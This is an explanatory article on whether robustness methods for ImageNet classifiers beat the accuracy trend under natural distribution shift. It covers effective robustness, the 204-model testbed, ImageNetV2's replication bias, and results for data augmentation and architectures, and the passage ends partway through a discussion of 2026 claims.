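# Do robustness methods for image classifiers beat the accuracy trend? Evidence from large model testbeds

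## What does robustness mean once accuracy is taken into account?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "throne". Researchers train it on a large set of labelled photographs and then measure its accuracy, the share of new photographs that it labels correctly. Since about 2012 the usual benchmark has been ImageNet, a collection of photographs taken from the web and checked by people. The standard version has 1,000 labels, more than a million training images and a validation set of 50,000 images that laboratories use to compare models.

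The validation images came from the same process as the training images, so researchers call accuracy on them in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In use, a classifier also has to label photographs taken in other places or for other purposes. Accuracy on those images is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the change in the data is a distribution shift. Most classifiers are less accurate after a shift, and a model whose accuracy holds up well is robust. Researchers have proposed many changes to make models more robust, such as altered training images, new architectures and new loss functions (the loss is the error score that training reduces). These changes are called robustness interventions.

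Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if its test set contains only unmodified images, as in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. A synthetic shift alters existing images, for instance by adding simulated fog to ImageNet's validation photographs. Most robustness research up to 2020 used synthetic shifts, which are easy to define and to apply to any image. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most interventions gave no robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but its gains were small. This finding depends on a definition of robustness that grew out of an attempt to collect the ImageNet test set a second time.

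### Collecting ImageNet twice

By 2019, laboratories had been tuning their models against the same 50,000 validation images for years. Some of the progress might have been adaptive overfitting, with models fitting the quirks of those particular images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this by collecting new images, following the original process as closely as possible.

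ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, all from a similar upload period. To select them, its makers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, grids of 48 candidate images for one class and asked them to pick out those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who picked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the class in the picture. The grids also included images from the original validation set, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they then drew ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as the old ones.

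Every model did worse on it, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Chance cannot account for this, since with 10,000 images the 95 percent confidence interval is at most one point either way. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

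new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, a widely used network, has 78.3 percent accuracy on the original set. This formula predicts 66.7 percent on ImageNetV2, close to the 67.0 percent it actually reached. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) later found similarly strong correlations on other image tasks, including satellite and wildlife photographs, but weaker ones for some shifts.

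Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. It would have brought less if newer models had merely learned the quirks of the old set. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop, although they could not exclude a form of it that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images and supported this by assembling two easier test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. On images that at least 70 percent of workers had picked, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original. On the ten most frequently picked images per class, it was 2.1 points above. For both sets, old and new accuracy again fell close to a straight line. How far accuracy falls therefore depends heavily on how strictly the collectors filter their images, but the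 line appeared under every filter they tried.

### How much of the drop belongs to the models

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) disputed the size of the drop after finding a flaw in the matching step. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Because the original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter and the Flickr candidates had not, a high estimate was more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an ImageNet image. Matching on these estimates therefore let harder images into ImageNetV2. When the team showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original set and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had found the new set marginally ahead. After correction for the bias, 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the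 average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The corrected scores still formed a line, but its slope was about 1.01 instead of 1.13. The larger gains that better models made on ImageNetV2 may therefore be an artefact, though a slope of 1 still shows no sign of diminishing returns.

Many photographs also show several things, while ImageNet accepts only one label for each. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, evaluated 315 models and found the familiar drop of roughly 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points. On a stricter metric, which requires a model to predict as many labels as the image has, it was 0 to 6. They attribute this to ImageNetV2 having more images with multiple valid labels, about 48 percent against 16 percent in the original set.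 That contrast should be treated with some caution, because different teams produced the two sets of labels, and an earlier hand check of 1,000 images from each set, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, put the shares at 34.4 and 30.0 percent.

Robustness would not help a model on images whose labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a recent human relabelling of the validation set and counted 11.1 percent of the original labels as errors. Of the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 67 percent were mislabelled.

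These corrections reduce the share of the drop that can be attributed to the classifiers. They affect comparisons between classifiers much less, because a mislabelled image that every model misses lowers all OOD accuracies together and so shifts the whole line. But Anzaku and colleagues also found that models differ widely in how well they rank several valid labels, so a change of metric can favour some models over others.

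### Effective and relative robustness

Raw OOD accuracy is a poor guide to which model is more robust because standard accuracy is a confounder, raising OOD accuracy whether or not a model has any special resistance to shift. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80 percent on the standard test set and 75 percent under shift, while model B scores 90 and 76. Model B has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under shift, compared with 5 for model A. The same problem can affect how a new training method is evaluated. If the method raises a network's ImageNet accuracy from 76 to 78 percent, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts a gain of about 2.2 points on ImageNetV2. A paper that reported only the ImageNetV2 gain could present it as robustness.

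Comparing accuracy drops instead of scores does not quite solve the problem, because the expected drop depends on accuracy. On the same trend line, a model with 60 percent accuracy loses 13.6 points and one with 80 percent loses 11.4, even though neither uses a robustness intervention.

Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what a standard model of equal ID accuracy would achieve. A standard model is one whose makers trained it only on the 1,000-class ImageNet training set and used no method aimed at robustness. Effective robustness, written ρ (rho), is

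ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁(f) is its ID accuracy, and acc₂(f) is its OOD accuracy. The function β gives the OOD accuracy that the accuracy trend predicts from a given ID accuracy. The value of ρ, in percentage points, is zero for a model on the trend and positive for a model above it.

Everything hangs on β, which has to be fitted anew for each shifted test set. The fit uses the standard models alone, 78 of the 204. Including models with interventions would pull the line towards them and hide part of the effect under study. Before fitting, Taori and colleagues convert every accuracy p, as a fraction between 0 and 1, to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the scale near both ends: going from 50 to 51 percent moves the logit by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 percent moves it by 0.70. On the stretched scale they fit a straight line,

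logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

and then convert the prediction back to a percentage. They chose the logit because it gave the best linear fits.

A straight line through raw percentages cannot be right at every accuracy level. The ImageNetV2 formula above gives a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18 percent on the original test set. It also predicts 18.8 percent for Fisher vectors, a pre-deep-learning method that scored 24.1. Recht and colleagues had already noticed that their data fitted better on a probit scale, which uses the normal distribution to stretch the ends in a similar way.

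Effective robustness has a loophole. An intervention can raise ρ while making the model worse at everything. One ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, that Taori and colleagues trained on blurred images has ρ = 1.3 on ImageNetV2, which looks respectable until one sees that its ID accuracy is 31.9 percent. The same network with ordinary training reaches 76.1. To catch such cases they add relative robustness, written τ (tau), which compares the model f′ that has the intervention with the same model f without it:

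τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

For the blur-trained network τ is worse than −30 points. The two quantities fit together, as a little algebra on the definitions shows:

τ(f′) = [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

The first bracket is the gain from moving along the accuracy trend, and the second is the gain from moving off it. An intervention with a positive τ but no change in ρ has made the model more accurate, and any other method that reached the same ID accuracy would have worked equally well. If an intervention has a positive ρ but a negative τ, the user would have been better off keeping the original model. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for both to be positive. Few models in their study met this standard, and none had large values of both.

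### One model, worked through

The most accurate model in the study was EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which Google trained with the help of 300 million extra images from an internal collection. Its ImageNet accuracy is 88.3 percent. The trend predicts 79.7 percent on ImageNetV2 for that accuracy, and the model scores about 80.8:

ρ = 80.8 − 79.7 ≈ 1.1 points

A standard model of this accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but this one lost 7.5, so the extra data removed about an eighth of the expected drop. Measuring relative robustness would require comparing this model with the same network trained without the extra images, which the study did not include.

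A ρ of 1.1 points for a single model is weak evidence by itself. The most accurate standard model in the study reaches 84.7 percent, so the prediction at 88.3 percent is an extrapolation that depends on the choice of scale. The raw-percentage line that Recht and colleagues fitted to models no better than 83 percent would have predicted about 77.8 percent and put ρ near 3. Standard models also scatter around their own trend. GoogLeNet, an early network with no robustness method, has a ρ of 1.0, and the ordinary ResNet-50 has −0.8. The 1.1 counts for more if other models with the same kind of training also land above the line.

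### A second meaning of the term

Some recent papers instead define "effective robustness" as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. Ponnock (2026) uses this ratio in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, a study of image networks that learn to copy the attention patterns of an already trained network, and notes that this definition conflicts with the older one.

The two measures can disagree, because the ratio tends to rise with accuracy even for models that sit on the trend. AlexNet's accuracy is 56.5 percent on ImageNet and 44.0 percent on ImageNetV2, a ratio of 0.78. PNASNet's is 82.9 and 72.2 percent, a ratio of 0.87. Both have a ρ within 0.3 points of zero in the data of Taori and colleagues, so PNASNet is clearly more robust by the ratio but about equally robust by the residual. Ponnock found the same conflict across training runs of different lengths, where the ratio rose steadily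 with longer training while the residual fell. That paper's main comparisons are between models of equal or nearly equal ID accuracy, for which both measures give the same ranking.

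## How was the 204-model ImageNet testbed built?

The trend line used to measure effective robustness depends on which models researchers fit it to and which photographs they test those models on. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions, which yielded about a billion predictions and made their testbed 100 times larger than those of earlier studies. They aimed to find patterns that hold across many existing methods and test sets, and proposed no new method or dataset.

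### The models

Taori and colleagues downloaded most of the 204 models and trained only about two dozen themselves, all of them ResNet-50s. Other researchers had trained the downloaded models for their own papers, each with its own recipe, and had published the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Every model in the testbed is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image.

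The 78 standard models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a family of networks from 2019. Another 30 models learned from far more data than the 1,000-class ImageNet training set. Their sources include a billion Instagram images, 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection, the YFCC set of 100 million images, and parts of the full ImageNet with its 21,841 classes. A further 86 models carry a robustness intervention. Sorting their entries in the paper's model list by method gives these counts:

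| Intervention | Models | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliasing | 27 | A blur filter inside the network, meant to keep its output steady when the image shifts slightly |
| Training on corruptions | 14 | ResNet-50s that saw fog, noise, blur or similar damage during training |
| AdvProp | 9 | EfficientNets that learn from adversarial images as well as ordinary ones |
| Randomised smoothing | 9 | ResNet-50s trained on noisy images so that small changes provably cannot alter their answer |
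| Adversarial training | 7 | Training on images altered, within a small budget, to cause the largest possible error |
| CutMix, mixup and Cutout | 7 | Training images that are pasted together, blended or partly erased |
| Rotation | 6 | ResNet-18s trained on rotated images |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 4 | More elaborate automatic distortions of training images |
| Stylised training images | 3 | Photographs repainted in other textures |

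The three groups add up to 194 models, ten short of the total. The main text lists 78 standard models, but the appendix lists 88, which would account for the missing ten.

Which models count as standard is also debatable. In the appendix, the standard group includes ten EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment or RandAugment, which apply automatically chosen changes to training images, while AugMix is listed as an intervention. Any gain from AutoAugment would therefore be partly built into the line, though the effect is probably small. On ImageNetV2, the AutoAugment models from EfficientNet-B1 to B7 lie between 0.1 points below the line and 0.3 points above it.

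### The natural test sets

Taori and colleagues chose test sets whose labels people had checked thoroughly, so that an ideal classifier would lose almost no accuracy on them.

The testbed includes all three versions of ImageNetV2 (the matched one and two easier ones), each under two JPEG compression settings. The main results use the matched version with compression close to that of the original validation set.

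ObjectNet shares 113 of its classes with ImageNet. A later reanalysis, which Taori and colleagues cite, found problems with ObjectNet's labels but still found a substantial accuracy drop after accounting for them.

Two more sets come from video. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 anchor frames and YTBB-Robust has 2,530. An anchor frame is a single video frame that the testbed treats as an ordinary photograph. The same clips are also used to test whether a model's answer changes on neighbouring frames.

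ImageNet-A is hard by design because it contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, selected from labelled images downloaded from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites. It covers 200 ImageNet classes, so a random guess is right 0.5 percent of the time. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to that. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet corresponds to at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line cannot describe this pattern, so Taori and colleagues fitted one line below ResNet-50's accuracy and another above it.

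The bend comes more from the filter than from any general property of the photographs. Something similar happened with Swag, a language test whose makers had also filtered its questions against existing models. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59 percent and a human expert scored 85 percent. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86 percent. Adversarial filtering can thus produce a test that is hard mainly for models that existed when it was made.

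### The synthetic test sets

The testbed lists 38 image corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Only 20 are distinct, because 18 appear twice, once computed in memory and once read from ImageNet-C, a public set of corrupted validation images saved as files. Taori and colleagues kept both versions because saving an image as a JPEG compresses it further, which can noticeably change a model's accuracy. With five severities each, the corruptions make up about 190 of the 213 conditions. The conclusions about natural shifts are based on far fewer conditions: the four sets of photographs and single video frames, the two tests on neighbouring frames, and ImageNet-A.

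Another set is a stylised copy of the ImageNet test images, in which an algorithm has repainted each photograph in the style of another picture. The remaining synthetic conditions are four adversarial attacks by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the pixels by a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. If the total change exceeds a fixed limit, it brings the image back within that limit, then repeats the process, here for 100 steps. Two of the attacks limit the change to any single pixel value, to 0.5 or 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The other two limit the total size of the change across the image. The attacks take a lot of computation, so most models were tested against them on only a tenth of the images.

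### Matching the classes and fitting the line

A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, but the ObjectNet images in the testbed cover only 113 of them. So that models aren't penalized for predicting a class the test set doesn't contain, the testbed discards the scores for all other classes and takes the class with the highest remaining score as the prediction. It computes ID accuracy only on validation images from the same 113 classes. It does the same for ImageNet-A with its 200 classes. The two video sets use 30 and 24 broader categories, each of which groups several ImageNet classes.

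A model's ID accuracy therefore differs from one comparison to the next, and only the ImageNetV2 comparison uses accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set. To check that this did not distort the results, Taori and colleagues redrew all their plots with full validation accuracy and found the same patterns. In 2021 they corrected a bug that had made accuracies on the ObjectNet classes about one percentage point too low.

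The next step is the logit-scaled fit to the standard models. Each model's accuracy has a 99.5 percent Clopper–Pearson interval, computed directly from the binomial distribution of the number of correct predictions. At 65 percent accuracy, the interval extends about 1.3 points either way on the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2. It widens to about 2.7 points on YTBB-Robust and 4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which is more than most interventions could be expected to gain.

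Taori and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the line by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples of the standard models, allowing repeats, fitted a line to each sample, and shaded the region that held 95 percent of the fits. This procedure treats the models as independent, but the appendix's standard group includes eight VGG networks and 16 EfficientNets, which are similar within each family, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the shaded region.

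The line fits most closely on ImageNetV2, where r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, is 1.00. It is 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 0.83 on the YTBB-Robust frames. Taori and colleagues attributed the weaker fit on YTBB-Robust to categories that match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps to the small number of images. Some of the scatter may also have come from their own error, since in 2021 they fixed a second bug that had produced erratic YTBB-Robust scores for some models.

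### Weak points of the design

The testbed collects downloaded models that may differ in architecture, training length and image processing all at once, so a difference in ρ between two of them rarely has a single clear cause. For example, three ordinary ResNet-50s from different research groups, with ImageNet accuracies between 75.7 and 76.1 percent, have ρ values of −0.8, −0.4 and 0.3 on ImageNetV2. Some of this 1.1-point spread is sampling error, but it is as large as the effective robustness of EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent. The cleanest comparisons involve the 14 ResNet-50s trained on corruptions, because Taori and colleagues also trained a plain ResNet-50 with the same recipe.

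The interventions are also unevenly represented. Anti-aliasing accounts for 27 of the 86 models with interventions, with three filter sizes on each of nine architectures. A result that holds for most of the 86 models is therefore weaker evidence about most kinds of intervention than the total suggests.

The testbed has no models trained with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises a model's worst error over a range of possible data distributions, or over predefined groups of examples, instead of its average error. Taori and colleagues knew of no DRO models already trained on ImageNet, and promised to add them when they became available. They also included no domain generalisation algorithms, which train on several kinds of data at once to cope with a new kind. They did not test shifts between demographic groups or regions of the world, and they acknowledge that this gap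 could harm underrepresented groups.

The paper by Taori and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, which publishes its reviews. One reviewer objected that ImageNet is itself carefully curated, which limits how much natural variation a study built on it can capture, and asked for other datasets. The same reviewer wondered why transfer learning, in which a model continues training on a new dataset, could not deal with the shift. Another reviewer answered that real applications need models that work without this extra step. The objection about ImageNet is harder to dismiss, and it means the findings apply only to photographs of roughly the same kinds of object.

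A second reviewer doubted the log-linear fit because ImageNet-A had already needed a different one, and the paper gave no rule for choosing a curve when a future dataset breaks the pattern. This reviewer also pointed out that relative robustness has no obvious baseline when the intervention is a new architecture, and criticised the lack of any discussion of domain generalisation. The published version discusses domain generalisation but still tests no algorithms for it. The paper's strongest supporter among the reviewers agreed that nobody had shown the log-linear fit to be the best choice, but thought a dataset on which it failed might be especially interesting. That is a reasonable defence of the fit as a description of the data, but ρ has no clear meaning on such a dataset until someone finds a replacement for the line.

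### Is ImageNetV2 a fair test?

The supporter's main complaint was that the paper relied on ImageNetV2 as its first example, just after Engstrom and colleagues had traced most of the accuracy drop on that dataset to noise in the selection frequencies.

Their simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that true selection frequencies s follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, written p₁, and a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates, written p_F. If n workers judge each image, the frequencies in the replica follow a mixture of the two:

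p₂(s) = n/(n + α + β) · p₁(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_F(s)

Engstrom and colleagues use α = β = 2 as an illustration. With these values and ten workers, 29 percent of the replica resembles the unfiltered candidate pool. With 40 workers the share falls to 9 percent, and adding more workers never brings it to zero.

Their new measurements alone would not be conclusive, because they paid workers twice as much as Recht and colleagues had and admitted only those with a good record. They therefore reanalysed the original judgements. Repeating the matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

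They then estimated in three ways how accurate the models would be if the two sets matched. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new 40-worker frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. That estimate still had the same noise, but less of it. Correcting it with the jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, gave 4.6 points. Modelling the true frequencies directly gave the 3.6 points quoted earlier. They suspected that differences between workers, which they had not modelled, might explain more of the drop.

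Because the bias shifts the whole line, it matters less for ρ than for Taori and colleagues' conclusion that even the best models are far from closing the gap on ImageNetV2. That conclusion assumes a better classifier could recover the whole drop.

In their rebuttal, Taori and colleagues cited a study that tested people, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). Five members of the study's team learned the 1,000 classes and labeled 2,000 images, half from each test set and shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it named anything the expert reviewers had accepted for that image. Each person's scores on the two sets were within one point of each other. Under the same scoring, the models in the study lost 5 to 8 points, with ResNet-50 falling from 84.2 to 75.7 percent and the best model from 95.5 to 89.6.

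One reason for caution is that three of the five people had reviewed the images months earlier, although the two newcomers did just as well. With 1,000 images per set, a difference of a point or two could also go unnoticed. Shankar and colleagues do not discuss the correction by Engstrom and colleagues, but both results can be true, because an image may be harder for a crowd worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures but easy for a trained person who spends a median of 26 seconds on it with 100 reference images per class. Still, if people can do equally well on both sets, the drop is not inherent in the images, and a classifier without it is possible in principle. The reviewer accepted that this changed the assessment but would still have put ObjectNet first, because its design is so different and a parallel study had found it the least correlated with other benchmarks.

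### Additions since 2020

In 2021, after publication, the team added linear models, random forests and weak networks to the testbed to support Miller and colleagues' study of about 3,000 models.

Newer evaluations cover a wider range of models but not always a wider range of shifts. Anzaku and colleagues took the 100 most accurate ImageNet models in timm, a public library, and added 215 chosen to cover other architectures, sizes and training methods. Their collection includes vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to each other and were absent from the 2020 testbed. But they tested only one natural shift, from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, and they studied scoring rules rather than fitting a trend and looking for models above it. Guo's 2026 work on mislabelled images also used ImageNetV2. Neither study repeats the 2020 comparison of interventions across several natural shifts.

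## Do data augmentation and architectural changes beat the accuracy trend?

Data augmentation alters the training images, for instance by erasing, blending or repainting parts of them, so that a network learns from more varied images than the dataset contains. It requires few extra resources and usually raises ID accuracy, and researchers have often presented it as a way to gain robustness. They have made similar claims for new architectures. In the 2020 testbed, nearly all of these models stayed close to the accuracy trend.

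### How the methods work

Cutout blanks out a square of each training image. If the square covers a dog's face, the network has to learn from the rest of the animal. Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. According to *mixup* (2017), this pushes a network to behave linearly between training examples, which should make its predictions less erratic on new images.

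Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that Cutout wastes pixels and that mixup makes unnatural pictures. CutMix fills the erased box with a piece of another image instead:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

ỹ = λ y_A + (1 − λ) y_B

Here x_A and x_B are the two images, and y_A and y_B are their labels. M is a mask that is 0 inside the box and 1 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The method draws λ at random between 0 and 1 and makes each side of the box √(1 − λ) times the matching side of the image, so the box covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image. With λ = 0.6, a cat patch covers 40 percent of a dog photograph, and the label becomes 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

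AutoAugment searches automatically for the combination of simple changes, such as rotation, that gives the best accuracy on a task. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, took its operations but dropped the search. They argued that networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on, while stacking many random changes soon ruins the image. AugMix therefore builds three short chains of one to three random operations, averages the results with random weights, and blends that average with the original image. It also adds a term to the loss:

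loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

JS = ⅓ (KL[p₀‖q] + KL[p₁‖q] + KL[p₂‖q])

L is the ordinary loss for the correct label y. The predictions for the original image and two AugMix versions of it are p₀, p₁ and p₂, and q is their average. KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ here is the weight of the extra term. That term is zero when all three predictions are identical, so it trains the network to make the same prediction whatever the distortion.

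Training on stylised images addresses a different weakness, the tendency of networks to rely on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time. The team then repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of a random painting, which destroys most of the useful texture. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81 percent of the time. As the team had expected of a network that relies on shape, it also coped better with almost every kind of distortion they tried except blurring.

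Anti-aliasing is an architectural change that blurs a convolutional network's internal maps before shrinking them. These networks usually shrink their maps by keeping only every second value, which makes the result depend on exactly where the object sits. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates this with the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the larger of each pair of neighbours gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the signal moves by one place, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the move and 0.75 throughout after it, which are much closer. Zhang found that the blur made ResNet-50 more stable under small shifts and raised its ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. However, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that, on images unlike the training photographs,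 a one-pixel shift can still change an anti-aliased network's answer up to 20 percent of the time.

### What counts as a gain

Networks can stray from the accuracy trend even without a robustness method. On ImageNetV2, the effective robustness ρ of such models ranges from −0.87 for WideResNet-101-2, a widened ResNet, to +1.01 for GoogLeNet. It varies even within one architecture, from −0.77 to +0.31 across six ResNet-50s that different groups trained without a robustness method.

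A ρ within about one point of zero is therefore weak evidence of anything when it comes from a single model. A smaller effect can still be credible if it appears in the same direction across many pairs of models. These are the ResNet-50 results of Taori and colleagues:

| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1 | −0.77 |
| Cutout | 77.1 | −0.65 |
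| Mixup | 77.5 | −0.54 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | −0.53 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | −1.10 |
| Anti-aliased, three filter sizes | 76.8 to 77.0 | −0.53 to −0.12 |
| Stylised images only | 60.2 | +1.40 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6 | +0.55 |
| Stylised and ordinary, then fine-tuned on ordinary | 76.7 | −0.04 |

Only CutMix and the network trained on stylised images alone fall outside the range of the standard models, and CutMix does worse than those models.

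CutMix still improves accuracy on both test sets. It raises ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points, to 78.6 percent. At this accuracy level, the trend predicts a gain of nearly 3 points on ImageNetV2, but the actual gain is about 2.5, so ρ drops by a third of a point. Relative robustness τ is clearly positive, and the network with CutMix is the better choice of the two. But any standard model that reached 78.6 percent by other means would be expected to do at least as well on ImageNetV2. The deeper ResNet-101 shows the same pattern. CutMix raises its ImageNet accuracy from 77.4 to 79.8 percent, while ρ falls from 0.01 to −0.39.

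The way Yun and colleagues chose which accuracy to report may explain part of these negative values. They trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, and reported the best validation accuracy reached during training. This slightly inflates ID accuracy, which makes a model look worse against the trend. The effect is unlikely to be large, but the differences are also small.

Training on stylised images gives the only apparent gain, but the evidence for it is weak. The network trained on stylised images alone has a ρ of 1.4, but two ResNet-50s in the standard group with similarly low ImageNet accuracy, about 61 and 62 percent, have ρ values of 0.94 and 0.98. It is also about 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than the plain ResNet-50, so its relative robustness is very poor. As Geirhos and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs back in, ImageNet accuracy recovered and ρ shrank to almost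 nothing. Their fine-tuned network is 0.73 points higher against the trend than the plain ResNet-50 it was compared with, but the six plain ResNet-50s differ among themselves by more than that.

Training on rotated images involves a similar tradeoff. Of the six ResNet-18s trained this way, the one with the highest ρ, 1.23, is also the least accurate on ImageNet, at 65.4 percent compared with 69.8 for the plain network. On ImageNetV2, it is nearly 4 points less accurate than the plain network.

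One reason heavy restyling helps so little may be that it changes images too much. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) links robustness to how many altered images stay close to the originals. AugMix produces many such images, while StyleAug, a restyling method, produces none and gave no robustness gains. This is only loose evidence about new photographs, because the study tested corruptions and adversarial attacks alongside shifts between domains.

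### Patterns across many pairs

The testbed allows a stronger test of anti-aliasing than of any single network, because it has 27 anti-aliased models and a plain version of each of their nine architectures. All 27 have higher ImageNet accuracy than the plain version. Their ρ on ImageNetV2 rose in 15 cases, fell in 11 and stayed the same in one, with an average change of −0.01 points. On ResNet-50, which Zhang used as the running example, ρ improved with every filter, but on ResNet-18 it fell with every filter, by up to a point. These results don't measure stability under small shifts, but they show that, on average, anti-aliasing raised ImageNetV2 accuracy by about as much as the trend predicts from the gain on ImageNet.

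The evidence for a small effect is stronger for AutoAugment. For EfficientNet-B1 to B5, the version trained with AutoAugment has a higher ρ than the plain version in all five pairs, by 0.45 points on average. This gain mostly moves plain EfficientNets from slightly below the trend line onto it, and it is tiny compared with the drop of 10 points or more between the two test sets.

These methods also show no consistent gains on the other photographic test sets. Among the ResNet-50 variants, Taori and colleagues found that only models trained on more data had consistently positive ρ and τ across the four dataset shifts. Some networks trained on image corruptions did gain on the YTBB-Robust video frames, but not on the other sets.

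### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

AlexNet, from 2012, and EfficientNet-B5, from 2019, are separated by seven years of architectural changes, including skip connections, channel reweighting, and automated architecture search. Accuracy rises from 56.5 percent for AlexNet to 83.1 percent for EfficientNet-B5 on ImageNet, and by about 29 points on ImageNetV2. But ρ rises only from −0.28 to +0.17, so less than half a point of the ImageNetV2 improvement lies off the trend.

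| Architecture | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | −0.28 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | −0.33 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | +0.27 |
| SENet-154 | 81.3 | −0.07 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5 | +0.48 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1 | +0.17 |

The Inception family comes closest to an exception. The first member, GoogLeNet, has a ρ of 1.01, and the next version, which adds batch normalisation (rescaling values inside the network during training), has 1.00. Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are also above the line, at 0.29, 0.50 and 0.32. It is unlikely that all five are above the line by chance, though they share design ideas and perhaps training methods, and the later, more accurate ones keep only part of the advantage. The advantage doesn't justify giving up several points of accuracy, and GoogLeNet is more than 13 points behind EfficientNet-B5 on ImageNet.

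### Claims from 2025 and 2026

A paper that introduces one method seldom has enough models to fit its own trend. Ponnock tried with 24 models whose ID accuracy lay between 82.5 and 89.3 percent, but judged that range too narrow to determine a trend line. The alternative is to compare models of equal ID accuracy, and several recent claims about natural shift look weaker in that comparison.

*CLIMP* (2026) trains models on images paired with text and replaces the usual transformer with Mamba, another kind of sequence network. Its best version averages 35.2 percent across five shifted versions of ImageNet, 2.0 points above the best transformer. The paper concludes that architecture can matter more than the amount of data for OOD robustness. But these are raw OOD accuracies, on which a more accurate model would be expected to lead anyway. The average also depends heavily on ImageNet-O, where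 the same Mamba model leads the best transformer by 8.0 points. If the average weights the five sets equally, its average lead on the other four is at most half a point.

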